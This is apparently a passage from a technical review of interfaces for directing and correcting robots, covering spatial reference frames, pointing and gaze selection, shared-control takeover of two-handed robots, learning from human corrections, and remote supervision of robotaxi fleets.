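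Participants recalled the robots' limits less completely than these ratings suggest. Nine mentioned that the robot couldn't vacuum under objects, seven that it couldn't open a closed door, and five that it couldn't reach beyond a certain range. People may understand a limit without mentioning it, so asking them to predict whether the robot could lift an object they hadn't tried would have measured their understanding more directly.

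Wang and colleagues call the study preliminary. They had no comparison condition because they knew of no comparable system, but they could have tested whether giving reasons helps by using the same interface without the labels. The study used no physical robot, and participants saw only a virtual one at the end of each task. In separate trials, a real robot completed 16 of 20 pick-and-place commands. The researchers checked GPT-5.1's records by hand beforehand, so the study can't show whether people would notice a mistaken refusal or an object the software had missed.

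### Whose left

Saying "the cup on the left" takes less effort than dragging a virtual copy, but the phrase can mean different cups. "Left" may mean the speaker's left, the robot's left, as with the supervisor across the table, or the left of another object. Chairs and coffee machines have a left side of their own because they have a front, but a plain round cup doesn't.

If a person or thing faces in the direction *φ*, measured anticlockwise from east, its left is the direction

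*ℓ* = (−sin *φ*, cos *φ*)

where the first number is the eastward part and the second the northward part. Suppose the supervisor faces north, the robot faces south, and a coffee machine between them faces east. The supervisor asks for "the cup to the left of the coffee machine".

| Frame | *φ* | "Left" means | Cup the robot should take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's | 90° | West | The one on the supervisor's left |
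| Robot's | 270° | East | The one on the supervisor's right |
| Coffee machine's | 0° | North | The one on the robot's side of the machine |

Software that converts instructions into coordinates can apply one frame consistently and show the user which one it is. A VLA has no such setting, and it was trained on recorded instructions whose writers may have used different frames, so the frame it applies could vary with the wording or the scene. The supervisor can avoid "left" by naming a landmark, as in "the cup next to the kettle", but this doesn't help if the kettle stands between the two cups. Pointing avoids the choice of frame.

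### Pointing along a ray

Pointing software usually treats a gesture as a ray, a straight line that starts at a point *o* and runs in a direction *u*:

*p*(*t*) = *o* + *tu*, with *t* ≥ 0

The simplest rule selects the first object the pointing ray hits. The ray may start at the head or the hand, and the two can lead to very different places. Suppose a person's eyes are 1.6 metres above the floor, and they hold an arm out level at 1.4 metres with the fingertip 60 centimetres in front of their eyes. The line from the eyes through the fingertip meets the floor 4.8 metres away, and to the person, the fingertip appears to point there. A ray along the arm is horizontal and never meets the floor.

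If the interface marks where the ray lands, the person can move their hand until the mark is on the target, wherever the ray starts. A ray from the head leaves both hands free, but it moves whenever the person turns their head.

As with a rotated overlay, the same error in angle causes a larger miss when the target is farther away. At a distance *d*, an error of *θ* misses the target by *d* tan *θ*, so an error of 3 degrees at 4 metres misses by 4 × tan 3° ≈ 0.21 metres, about twice the distance between the cups.

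On the floor, the miss can be much larger because the ray meets the surface at a shallow angle. A ray from 1.6 metres up must point 21.8 degrees below horizontal to reach a spot 4 metres away. If it points only 18.8 degrees below, it lands 4.7 metres away, 70 centimetres too far.

### Snapping to a detected object

Software can compensate for poor aim by snapping, which means selecting the detected object nearest to the ray even if the ray misses it. A person whose aim is 3 degrees off can still select a box that stands alone 4 metres away. When two objects are close together, snapping works only if the error is less than half the angle between them. With a 3-degree error, objects 4 metres away need to be more than about 42 centimetres apart, and a person choosing between cups 10 centimetres apart needs to stand within about 95 centimetres of them.

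Snapping can also select the wrong object when the supervisor's aim is perfect, because it chooses only among objects that the software has detected. If the software has detected the full cup but not the empty one beside it, and the supervisor points exactly at the empty cup, the software selects the full one. Without snapping, it would have selected neither cup, and the supervisor would have known that something was wrong.

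Limiting how far the software may snap doesn't solve this, because a limit loose enough to allow for a 3-degree pointing error at 4 metres lets the software select anything within 21 centimetres of the ray, including the full cup.

In X-OOHRI, a white circle appears only when the ray hits an object with stored actions. If no circle appears on the empty cup, the supervisor can suspect that the software has missed it. They would then need a way to add it, as people did with the missing toys in the study by Wozniak and colleagues.

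### Pointing to a place and naming a direction

A mobile robot needs to know where to stop and which way to face. Iglesius, Kobayashi and Uranishi (2026), in *MRPoS*, let people point to the place and say the direction. Wearing a HoloLens 2, the user points at the floor and says something like "Make an object here facing the tissue box". The software records the spot ten times a second and groups points that lie within 15 centimetres of each other. Speech recognition and a language model extract the name of the landmark, whose position is already in a database. If the chosen place is (*x*, *y*) and the landmark is at (*x*ₗ, *y*ₗ), the robot should face at the angle

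*α* = atan2(*y*ₗ − *y*, *x*ₗ − *x*)

So the robot receives a position and an angle and never has to interpret the word "left". Before the robot moves, the headset shows a virtual beacon at the chosen place. The robot sets off when the user points at the beacon and says "Go".

Sixteen people compared this interface with an earlier one from the same group, in which users placed and turned each beacon by tapping a finger in mid-air. The errors are average distances and angles from the goals the researchers had marked.

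| | Finger taps | Pointing and speech |
|---|---|---|
| Time to place one beacon | 17.2 s | 5.4 s |
| Time to place three beacons | 42.9 s | 17.9 s |
| Position error, one beacon | 8.4 cm | 8.0 cm |
| Position error, three beacons | 4.9 cm | 5.9 cm |
| Direction error, one beacon | 4.7° | 8.3° |
| Direction error, three beacons | 3.0° | 3.8° |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 35.3 | 21.7 |

Pointing and speech significantly reduced time and workload, and position errors didn't differ significantly. Direction errors were larger with speech, but the difference was significant only in the task with three beacons. Iglesius and colleagues attribute the larger errors to how the software calculates the angle from two positions. If a landmark is 1 metre away, placing the beacon 8 centimetres to one side turns the robot by about 4.6 degrees.

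People also used fewer "add" and "edit" actions to place three beacons with speech, averaging 1.7 compared with 3.4 for finger taps. This doesn't mean that they made fewer corrections, because speech can place all three beacons in one action, while taps require at least three. Participants averaged about 0.7 actions above the minimum with speech and 0.4 with taps.

Placing several beacons at once also creates a new kind of error. The software makes one beacon for each name it recognises and puts the beacons where the user pointed longest. If it recognises only two of three names, one place gets no beacon and the other beacons may face the wrong landmarks. The user can see the error from the beacons before sending the robot anywhere.

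### Looking at the target

A position error of 6 to 8 centimetres may be acceptable for parking a robot but is too large for choosing between cups 10 centimetres apart. *Gaze2Act* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the operator's gaze to select an object for a VLA. The operator wears glasses with a camera and eye tracker, looks at the object and says a keyword. Software outlines that object in the glasses' image, divides the robot's camera image into candidate objects, and selects the one whose appearance matches best.

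The vision-language-action model receives the robot's camera image with the selected object outlined, along with a separate encoding of the object's position and appearance. The operator can then give a verbal instruction as general as "hand over the outlined object". When the task involves a particular part of the object, such as grasping a hammer by its handle, the software also highlights the spot the operator looked at.

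Zuo and colleagues compared this with three word-based versions of the same VLA on a humanoid robot. Two of them, RoboGround and ControlVLA, use separate software to turn the words into a mask that marks the object in the picture. The table gives averages over ten tasks that required choosing the right object, with 50 trials per task.

| How the VLA learns which object is meant | Reached for the right object | Completed the task |
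|---|---|---|
| Words alone | 33.6% | 24.2% |
| Words turned into a mask (RoboGround) | 60.6% | 44.6% |
| Words turned into a mask (ControlVLA) | 68.0% | 46.4% |
| Gaze (Gaze2Act) | 93.0% | 89.0% |

Gaze wasn't the most accurate method in every task. With cups like those in the training data, RoboGround chose correctly in 96 per cent of trials and Gaze2Act in 92 per cent, a difference of two trials. Gaze was clearly more accurate with a transparent bottle. Gaze2Act chose correctly in 88 per cent of those trials, compared with 40 per cent for the best word-based method.

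The researchers gave the word-based versions specific instructions that a person would understand, such as "handover the croissant", so these results don't show that the words were ambiguous. In the scenes with two or three similar objects, the VLA that relied on words alone still chose correctly in only 34 per cent of trials, no better than guessing. Much of the benefit may therefore come from giving the policy an accurate outline of the object. An operator could also provide that outline by clicking on the robot's camera picture, but the experiment didn't compare gaze with clicking or pointing.

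Gaze may help less when objects look alike, which is when it should be most useful. The software matches objects by appearance and doesn't use their positions, so two identical lidded cups would match almost equally well even though the operator is clearly looking at one of them. It also always selects the best match among the candidates, so it would choose another object if it failed to separate the intended object from the background.

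In another test, the operator selected a different object while the robot was moving. The robot succeeded in 14 of 30 trials, compared with four for RoboGround and five for ControlVLA. Because it failed in more than half the trials, the supervisor at the table should stop the arm before choosing the other cup.

### Words and sketches in game worlds

Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, an agent that plays 3D video games, accepts a wider range of instructions. It receives the same picture as a human player and controls the game with keyboard and mouse commands. According to the SIMA Team (2025), in *SIMA 2*, users can type instructions, supply an image, or draw on the current game picture to mark an object, place or path. (A supervisor can draw on a robot's camera picture in the same way, even to correct a policy in mid-action.)

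In one example, the user sketched a tree and told the agent to find an object of that kind and interact with it appropriately. The agent found a tree and chopped it down. This shows that it recognised what the sketch depicted, but any tree would have satisfied the instruction. The example does not show whether the agent can identify one particular object, such as the empty one of two similar cups.

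The scored tests used only text instructions and compared SIMA 2 with SIMA 1 and human players. SIMA 2 roughly doubled SIMA 1's success rate and came close to human performance in games it had trained on. The tests measured whether the agent completed a task, so a failure could mean that it misunderstood the instruction, explored badly or pressed the wrong keys. The SIMA Team gives examples of sketches and clarifying questions but does not count how often the agent identified the right object or asked a question when it should have.

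A mark on a game picture also stops lining up with its object when the agent turns, because the object moves across the picture or out of it. The agent then has to recognise the object from a new angle, and the SIMA Team describe the agent's memory as relatively short. X-OOHRI and MRPoS avoid this problem by storing places in the room's coordinates.

### Showing the selection before acting

A supervisor who indicates a cup by pointing, speaking or looking can't be sure the robot has selected the same one until the robot shows its selection and the supervisor checks it. An outline around the cup in a live video shows the selection clearly. A spoken reply such as "Taking the cup on the left" may be as ambiguous as the original instruction.

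X-OOHRI's previews and MRPoS's beacons show the user what the software has understood. Gaze2Act draws its outline for the policy. Zuo and colleagues don't describe showing it to the operator, but a screen beside the robot could display it. The policy may not follow even a correct outline. The 93 per cent figure is based on where the robot reached, so the remaining errors could include both wrong outlines and correct ones that the VLA didn't follow. With that display, the supervisor could catch a wrong outline before the arm moves, but would also need to see the planned motion to catch the policy's failure to follow a correct one in time.

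Confirmation takes time on every command, while a wrong selection costs time only occasionally. Let *q* be the probability of a wrong selection, *c* the proportion of wrong selections that the person catches, *t* the time to confirm, and *L* the time lost when the robot acts on a wrong selection. Ignoring the time needed to select again, confirmation saves time on average if

*qcL* > *t*

If each confirmation takes 2 seconds and people catch 90 per cent of errors, confirmation saves time at Gaze2Act's 7 per cent error rate when a mistake takes more than about 32 seconds to fix. Returning the wrong book to a shelf might take less than that, but cleaning up spilt coffee would take longer. At ControlVLA's 32 per cent error rate, the threshold falls to about 7 seconds. Confirmation is justified at much lower error rates when a mistake could injure someone or break something, since the harm isn't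 only lost time.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a robot should ideally ask for approval only when it is uncertain. This would save time, but it wouldn't help if the software had detected only the full cup, because with a single candidate the robot wouldn't register any uncertainty. The decision to ask should therefore also depend on how much harm a mistake could do. Asking every time isn't safe either, because people may stop looking, as with frequent alerts, and *c* then falls towards zero.

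A quicker alternative is for the agent to outline the object it has selected and start after a second unless the person objects. This adds only a short delay when the selection is right, but if the supervisor is looking elsewhere, the agent goes ahead without the supervisor having checked it. A robot could reasonably work this way when fetching a book, but wait for an explicit yes before touching a cup that might be full.

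## Taking over a two-armed robot from its learned policy

Once the robot has grasped the full cup, pointing at the empty one isn't enough, because the full cup has to go back on the table without spilling. If the policy can't do that, the supervisor has to take over while the robot is holding the cup. *Hand-in-the-Loop* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this for a robot with two arms and two five-fingered hands. Each arm can move in seven independent ways and each hand in 21, so control of 56 movements has to pass from the policy to the person without a jolt.

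The operator wears gloves that measure finger movements, and a VR controller on the back of each glove tracks the wrist. Neither hand is free to press a button, so the operator starts the takeover with a foot pedal.

### Why the robot jumps

In ordinary teleoperation, the robot copies the absolute pose of the operator's hand, so a half-closed human hand produces a half-closed robot hand. But if the operator took over while the robot's fingers were bent 60 degrees around the cup and their own were bent 20 degrees, the command would switch from 60 to 20 in a single step. The robot's hand would open and the cup would fall. Li and colleagues call this sudden change a gesture jump.

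One way to keep the robot from jumping at takeover is to have the operator match its pose first. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) describes an interface that shows the two poses side by side. After takeover, the software moves the robot's fingers from the policy's last command to the operator's live one over two seconds. This prevents a sudden movement, but the operator lacks full control of the fingers for those two seconds, which is as long as the supervisor at the table had to prevent the grasp.

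Li and colleagues instead make the robot copy only how the operator's hand has moved since takeover. If the operator bends a finger from 20 to 25 degrees, the robot's finger bends from 60 to about 65. The actual calculation uses fingertip positions rather than joint angles. For each finger *i*, the software looks for a robot pose that satisfies

*r*ᵢ(*t*) − *r*ᵢ(*t*₀) ≈ *m*ᵢ(*t*) − *m*ᵢ(*t*₀)

where *t*₀ is the moment of takeover, *r*ᵢ is the vector from the robot's wrist to its fingertip, and *m*ᵢ is the same vector for the operator, scaled to the robot's hand. If the operator's hand stays still, so does the robot's. When the operator's thumb and a finger come close together, the software gives priority to closing the robot's pinch, because a small error would make the fingertips miss each other. It also keeps the fingers from colliding and discourages sudden changes.

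With this relative retargeting, the operator's hand and the robot's hand stay in different poses, so the operator can run out of room to move before the robot does. The operator then has to disengage, reposition their hand and engage again, much as people lift a computer mouse at the edge of a desk.

### Sharing control of the arms and hands

The arms work differently. The software measures the velocity *v* of the operator's wrist over 0.04 seconds, smooths it, and adds the resulting movement to the position the policy has chosen:

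target = policy's position + *gv*Δ*t*

Here *g* sets how strongly the robot responds, and Δ*t* is the length of one control step. A similar rule handles rotation. When the operator's wrist stops, the added movement fades to zero, so no unwanted offset builds up. But if the policy is still driving the arm, the arm can keep moving after the operator's hand stops. A supervisor who nudged the arm away from the full cup and then paused might see the policy steer it back.

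Li and colleagues write the complete command as

*a* = (*F*ₐ(*π*ₐ, *u*ₐ; *β*ₐ), *F*ₕ(*π*ₕ, *u*ₕ; *β*ₕ))

The subscripts stand for arms and hands, *π* is the policy's command, *u* is the person's input, and *β* is the weight of the person's authority. *F*ₐ is the arm rule above, and *F*ₕ is the relative retargeting of the fingers. Separate weights could let a supervisor move an arm while the policy keeps the hand closed around the cup. In full takeover, the person's input dominates, which suits correcting a serious error. In shared control, which Li and colleagues call copilot mode, the policy remains the main controller and the person makes small corrections.

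Combining two commands can produce a movement that nobody chose. A generic weighted average, which is not the arm rule used in *Hand-in-the-Loop*, shows why. Suppose the policy commands 10 millimetres to the right, the person commands 20 millimetres to the left, and the person's weight is 0.3:

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = +1

The arm moves 1 millimetre to the right. If the policy was going round one side of a glass and the person round the other, this could send the arm into the glass. The person needs a weight above one third to move the arm left. Simple addition, with *g* = 1, would move it 10 millimetres to the left, which is the right direction but half the distance the person commanded.

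A fixed weight can also make a correction slow. *BlenDAgger* (Smith, Sun and colleagues, 2026) varies the weight instead. The person gets more control when they push harder, when their command disagrees with the policy's, or when the scene is unlike the policy's training data. In a simulated coffee-making task, Smith and colleagues timed how long the robot took to come within 20 per cent of the commanded direction and speed. The median was 0.15 seconds when the person had full control, 0.20 seconds with the varying weight, and 1.15 seconds with a fixed, equal weight. The delay with the fixed weight would use up more than half of the supervisor's two seconds.

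Smith and colleagues also retrained the coffee-making policy on the corrections from each method. After three rounds, it succeeded in 5 per cent of attempts with data from full control, 15 per cent with the fixed weight and 27 per cent with the varying weight. The slowest interface produced a better policy than the fastest, so a designer who judged interfaces only by the retrained policy could choose one that is poor at stopping mistakes.

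People may not notice such differences. In a study of 14 novices operating a real robot arm, tasks took less time with the varying weight than with full control. Their workload ratings did not reliably differ, and they did not find the blended movement smoother, although its commands changed much less abruptly at each switch.

### How well operators worked after taking over

Li and colleagues compared their method with three others. Direct switching copies the operator's absolute pose. The delta-command method applies changes in the ordinary teleoperation command to the pose the robot had at takeover. The Jacobian method converts each small fingertip movement into changes in the joint angles.

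In the first test, the robot held a drill or a bread clip while the operator took control three times per trial, for a total of 30 takeovers with each combination of method and object. Compared with direct switching, relative retargeting reduced the average jump in the command by 99.8 per cent with the bread clip and 99 per cent with the drill. These figures mostly confirm that the software works as designed, since a relative command can't change much until the operator's hand moves. The better evidence is that direct switching often made the robot drop the tool or release the drill's trigger, whereas relative retargeting kept the grasp stable in nearly every trial.

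For the second test, two operators started with the intervention already active and made five attempts each at two tasks.

| Method | Time to pick up and place parts | Failed grasps in 10 trials | Time to pick up the drill | Pressed the drill's trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian | 68.0 s | 14 | 19.4 s | 7 of 10 |
| Delta-command | 56.7 s | 9 | 17.3 s | 8 of 10 |
| Direct teleoperation | 52.9 s | 8 | 15.5 s | 10 of 10 |
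| Relative retargeting | 42.8 s | 1 | 14.4 s | 8 of 10 |

Relative retargeting was 19 per cent faster than direct teleoperation at placing parts, but most of that gain came from one operator, whose average time fell from 61.9 to 45.6 seconds. The other operator's average fell only from 43.9 to 40.0 seconds. Direct teleoperation was the only method with which operators managed to press the drill's trigger every time. Li and colleagues attribute this to the slightly different feel of the relative mapping and the lack of touch feedback to help operators find the trigger.

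Neither test required the operators to notice an error. In one they switched control repeatedly, and in the other they began in control. The results show that a person can correct the robot without making it drop what it holds, but not that they would start correcting it in time.

### What the policy learns from a correction

A takeover rescues the current attempt, and training on a recording of it can improve later ones. In DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), developers run a policy, collect an expert's actions in the situations it reaches, add them to the training data, and train again. In the human-gated version, HG-DAgger, a person watches the policy run and takes over when they think it's necessary.

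Li and colleagues trained a vision-language-action model on 20 hours of teleoperation across three two-handed tasks, including unscrewing an assembly with a drill. They then trained separate versions with one extra hour of ordinary demonstrations, full takeovers or shared control. Each version attempted each task ten times and earned points for completed stages. Correction data, from full takeovers and shared control, produced scores 19 per cent higher on average than standard teleoperation data. Shared control generally did best, perhaps because its recordings stay closer to what the policy would do alone. With only ten attempts per task, its advantage over full takeover is less certain than the benefit of corrections.

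Developers also have to decide which action to record as correct. Shared control executes a mixture of the person's and the policy's commands, so in the averaging example the policy would learn to move 1 millimetre right although the person wanted to go left. Smith and colleagues tried training only on the person's part of the command, which gave 23 per cent success after three rounds, compared with 27 per cent for the mixture. The mixture may do well because people keep adjusting until the combined movement looks right. The system with the two-second transition records the operator's live command.

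People's corrections are also more consistent in some directions than in others. Someone plugging in a charger might always correct its height in the same way but approach the socket from various angles. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, use a second model to predict the average human correction and its standard deviation *σ* in each of *D* dimensions of an action. They then limit how far the new policy may depart from the predicted correction:

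*ρ* = (1/*D*) Σ (*a*ⱼ − *h*ⱼ)² / *σ*ⱼ²

where *a*ⱼ is the new action and *h*ⱼ the action a person would probably have chosen. A 2-millimetre departure adds 4 to the sum if people's corrections vary by 1 millimetre, but only 0.04 if they vary by 10. Across four tasks, the resulting policies succeeded in 91.2 per cent of attempts, compared with 57.5 per cent for an earlier method with the same amount of new data.

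None of these recordings contains the reason for the correction. If a supervisor lifts the gripper away from a mug, the recording doesn't show whether the mug was full, fragile or the wrong one. In *OOPSIERECOVER* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026), the supervisor therefore also describes the problem in words, such as "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate". A vision-language model turns the description and the recording into a rule with a condition for when it applies, and software uses the rule to choose among the VLA's proposed actions. With five to eight corrections per task, task progress on real robots was 61.0 per cent, compared with 35.1 per cent for the next-best method.

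The software sets the rule's trigger at the mildest violation recorded just before the person took over. If the person reacted late, the recording might include only severe violations, and the robot would then wait too long before correcting itself.

### Two hands with different jobs

The operator's hands often do different kinds of work. In 1987, the psychologist Yves Guiard proposed that they act like links in a chain, in which the non-preferred hand sets a frame of reference and the preferred hand does finer work within it. A right-handed writer, for example, positions the paper with the left hand and forms the letters with the right. The left hand usually moves first and makes larger, less frequent movements.

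A robot's arms can divide a task in the same way. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tasks, the left arm lifts a cable while the right arm aligns the charger and plugs it in. Guiard's account suggests that taking over only one arm could cause errors. If the person guides a cup into a rack with the right arm while the policy holds the rack with the left, and the rack moves 5 millimetres, the person's placement will be off by 5 millimetres. The policy should therefore keep the holding arm still, or the person should control both arms.

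A supervisor can also use both hands without driving the robot's two arms. In a virtual scene, they can hold a miniature copy of the table in one hand, turn it to a convenient angle, and point at a cup with the other. This fits Guiard's account closely, and because neither hand corresponds to a robot arm, there is no pose to match and no jump. The drawback is that the small scale magnifies pointing errors. In a one-tenth copy, cups 10 centimetres apart are 1 centimetre apart, and a 2-millimetre slip of the hand equals 2 centimetres on the real table. The miniature suits inspecting the scene and choosing an object, but rescuing a slipping cup calls for direct control of the arms.

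Experiments on desktop computers have compared one hand with two. In *A Study in Two-Handed Input* (1986), Buxton and Myers found that people located and selected text faster when one hand scrolled and the other selected. In *Two-Handed Input in a Compound Task* (1994), Kabbash, Buxton and Sellen compared ways of choosing colours while drawing. In the best one, the left hand positioned a transparent palette and the right hand worked through it, as Guiard's account would predict. Participants in both experiments did the tasks themselves rather than overseeing a machine. Li and colleagues did not compare one hand with two.

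### Asking less of the person

Driving 56 movements takes special equipment and close attention. Three other systems reduce this work. *VR-DAgger* (Zurbrügg, Portela and colleagues, 2026) lets the robot fail unattended in a simulator and later shows a person the moments when the policy was most uncertain. *RoboPrompt* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lets people steer a working robot with a few marks or words. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows the policy's next movements in a headset so that the person can take over before an error.

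| System | What the person watches | What the person supplies | Evidence on effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| VR-DAgger | Three two-second clips from a failed run | A demonstration from one of those moments onwards | About 11 s per correction, compared with 19 s when watching whole runs |
| RoboPrompt | The robot at work | A point, a drawn path or a rough direction | No teleoperation device; first-time users had a five-minute introduction |
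| Preview and takeover | The robot and its next 1.5 s of planned motion | Hand control until the preview looks acceptable | Effort not compared directly |

VR-DAgger saves time because nobody has to watch the robot live. In three simulated tasks with a robotic hand, policies trained using its clips did about as well as those trained by people who watched every failed run in full. After 100 corrections, VR-DAgger's policies were slightly better at placing a pan on a burner (72 versus 67 per cent success). On harder versions of the drawer and valve tasks, however, they succeeded 86 and 92 per cent of the time, compared with 92 and 98 per cent for full viewing. This approach suits training but can't stop a real robot from breaking a cup, because the correction comes after the failure.

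RoboPrompt works while the robot is moving. A small model turns the person's mark into a draft movement, and the robot's policy refines it. A setting *γ* determines how much the policy may change the draft. At 0 the robot follows the draft exactly, and at 1 it ignores the draft. The system raises *γ* over successive action chunks, so the person's influence fades. The robot moved in the requested direction after at least 97 per cent of interventions. On a task that involved putting bread in a toaster, six first-time users made about as much progress as experienced ones but had to intervene more often. The system can't yet control individual fingers, so it could steer an arm away from the full cup but couldn't adjust a five-fingered grip.

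Jiang and colleagues' preview contains 30 actions at 20 a second, and the robot normally carries out ten before the policy predicts again. The preview continues during a takeover, so the supervisor can see what the policy would do next before giving control back. With other takeover interfaces, the supervisor has to guess. If the preview still ends at the full cup, the supervisor should keep control of the arm.

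With five correction sessions per condition, Jiang and colleagues' system raised average success on four real tasks to 70.3 per cent, compared with 44.0 per cent for HG-DAgger. The two systems differed in both the timing of the corrections and the way the policy learned from them. Jiang and colleagues' system trains the policy to prefer the person's actions over its own predictions, whereas HG-DAgger trains it to imitate the person. In separate tests with the least training data, early takeover raised success on all four tasks with the preference method, but on only two with imitation.

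Late corrections can also be useful. When Jiang and colleagues trained HG-DAgger on a mixture of early and late corrections, it averaged 52 per cent over the four tasks, almost the same as the 54 per cent for their own method with early corrections only. An imitating policy may learn from examples of recovery what to do after an error. The preference method averaged only 12 per cent with the same mixture.

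Early takeover also makes false alarms hard to count. If the supervisor stops an arm that was only passing the full cup, nobody sees that it would have gone on to the empty one. In a simulator, researchers could let a copy of the robot continue without the takeover and check whether the predicted error occurs.

### Errors that trigger no request

*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robot policies, distinguishes systems in which a person decides when to take over from those in which software decides. Letting software decide can free the person from having to watch constantly. *TimelyDAgger* (2026) lists several signals the software can use, such as disagreement between policies or an unfamiliar situation.

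Relying on uncertainty to decide when a robot needs help can miss mistakes, as VR-DAgger's signal shows. The software runs the policy ten times on the same observation, with parts of the network randomly switched off, and calculates how much the predicted actions vary. Suppose the two cups stand 10 centimetres apart. If five predictions lead to each cup, their positions have a variance of 25 square centimetres. If all ten lead to the full cup, which is the wrong one, with a standard deviation of half a centimetre, the variance is 0.25, a hundred times smaller. The robot would therefore ask for help in the first case but not in the second, where it is certain to take the wrong cup.

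In VR-DAgger, the simulator at least reports that the run failed, and the person then sees clips of the three moments when the policy's uncertainty was highest, even if it was fairly low throughout. But the clips may miss the mistake if uncertainty was low when it happened. This could be one reason watching whole runs worked better on some of the harder tasks.

A request for help can instead depend on something outside the policy. *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (2026) describes a robot that calls a person when the forces it measures differ from those it predicted. A similar check could detect that a cup predicted to be empty was full, but only once the robot had begun to lift it. A preview works earlier and doesn't depend on the policy's uncertainty, but somebody has to watch it and know which cup the robot should take.

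### Why people intervene less often

Developers often treat a falling number of interventions as a sign of progress, but the number depends on the person as well as the policy. With RoboPrompt, the average fell from 2.86 to 1.60 per attempt over three tasks as Zou and colleagues retrained the policy. Success rates also rose, which suggests that the policy had improved. But experienced users of RoboPrompt intervened less than beginners did with the same policy, because they prevented failures instead of recovering from them.

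Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, offer a model that separates the two causes. A person steps in when the errors over the last *w* steps add up to more than they will tolerate:

*c*(*t* − *w*) + … + *c*(*t*) > *α*

Here *c* is how bad each action seems to the person and *α* is their threshold for intervening. Interventions become rarer if the policy's errors shrink, but also if *α* rises because the person is distracted or has come to trust the robot. Zhu and colleagues assumed, but did not measure, that attention falls as a policy improves. They did see people supervising a simulated car react too late or wait to find out whether it would recover by itself.

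When a supervisor intervenes less often, the robot may be making fewer errors or the supervisor may be missing more of them. If a robot makes 20 errors a day and the supervisor catches 18, a drop to nine interventions a month later could mean that the robot now makes ten errors and the supervisor still catches 90 per cent, or that it still makes 20 and the supervisor catches 45 per cent. Testing the robot without help would distinguish these cases, and Zhao and colleagues switched off interventions when they measured success. On their simulated bowl task, the better policy had needed slightly more help during training, with an intervention rate of 27.4 per cent compared with 26.2 per cent for the earlier method.

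Software can also reduce the number of human interventions by intervening itself. *UniIntervene++* (2026) uses a learned agent to decide when to intervene, what to do and when to return control, with a person as a backstop. Fewer human interventions would then be weak evidence of how well the policy performs or how closely the person is paying attention.

Inattention also affects what the robot learns, because late corrections demonstrate how to escape a crash but not how to stay on course. When Zhu and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid on equal amounts of correction data from a simulated expert, its reward was about 20 per cent lower with late corrections than with prompt ones.

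*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a filter that gives less weight in training to the hesitation and abrupt movements around each takeover. Developers should keep recordings of those moments to evaluate the interface, because they show how long the person took to react and whether the handover went smoothly. A second person could also review a sample of the stretches in which nobody intervened and count the errors the supervisor missed.

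## Remote staff who supervise robotaxis and home robots

One person can supervise several machines if they rarely need correcting. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, relies on this. It has about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). At 1X, remote staff operate NEO, a humanoid robot for household chores, and each of them controls one robot at a time. A Waymo car requests help automatically and can reject the advice it receives. NEO's owner requests help, and a remote operator then moves the robot's body directly.

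### What a Waymo car asks

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car reaching roadworks with cones in an unusual pattern. The car sends a remote agent a request to confirm which lane the cones close. The agent sees live pictures from the car's outside cameras and a 3D graphic of what the car perceives, and can rewind to see what happened before the request. With both views, the agent can spot a cone that the car has missed.

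Remote staff can mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane, or propose a path round an obstacle. They also handle simpler requests, such as checking whether the car is clean. The car compares each answer with its sensor data and can refuse it. In one of Waymo's videos, the car waits before taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it.

Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026), one of seven company replies to his questions about remote staff, adds that the car resolves most requests itself before an agent answers. Agents wait in a shared pool, answer a request, usually within seconds, and return to the pool. They don't watch the cars for mistakes. A person therefore looks only when the car requests help, and if the car misreads the cones with high confidence, it may never send a request.

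Waymo's agents cannot steer, with one exception that Waymo has used only in training. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 miles an hour. According to the letters, other companies set different limits. Tesla accepts direct input from a remote operator when the car is stationary, and limits the car's speed and acceleration. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, rules out remote driving. Zoox, another robotaxi company, shows its staff the car's planned actions as well as what it sees and hears, so they can judge an action before it happens.

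The one-way signal delay between a Waymo car and a remote agent is about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those in the Philippines, where about half of the agents work. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 3.5 metres in 250 milliseconds. This delay would matter a great deal to someone steering the car, but hardly at all to someone telling a stationary car which lane is closed.

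### How many machines one person can serve

Researchers call the number of robots that one person can handle at once the fan-out. If each robot can work unattended for a time *N* and then needs a person's attention for a time *A*, the limit is

fan-out ≤ *N*/*A* + 1

If each robot can work alone for ten minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one person can supervise at most 11 robots. While the person spends a minute on each of the other ten, the first robot works alone, and it needs help again just as the person becomes free.

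Waymo has about 43 cars for each agent on duty. If a request took an agent 30 seconds, each car would have to run about 21 minutes between requests for the agents to keep up. This estimate is rough because some cars are always parked and Waymo keeps its actual ratio of operators to vehicles confidential.

The attention time includes the time a person needs to understand a scene they haven't been watching. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) measured this in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* They showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to place the cars on a plan of the road and say how fast each was moving. People placed the cars more accurately after longer scenes, up to about 7 to 12 seconds, while their judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds.

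Suppose an agent needs 10 seconds to understand the scene and 20 seconds to answer. An interface that halved the answering time would cut the total only from 30 to 20 seconds. With ten minutes between requests, the fan-out would rise from 21 to 31, whereas halving the total time would raise it to 41. Waymo's rewind function may help agents understand a scene, but watching the recording also takes time.

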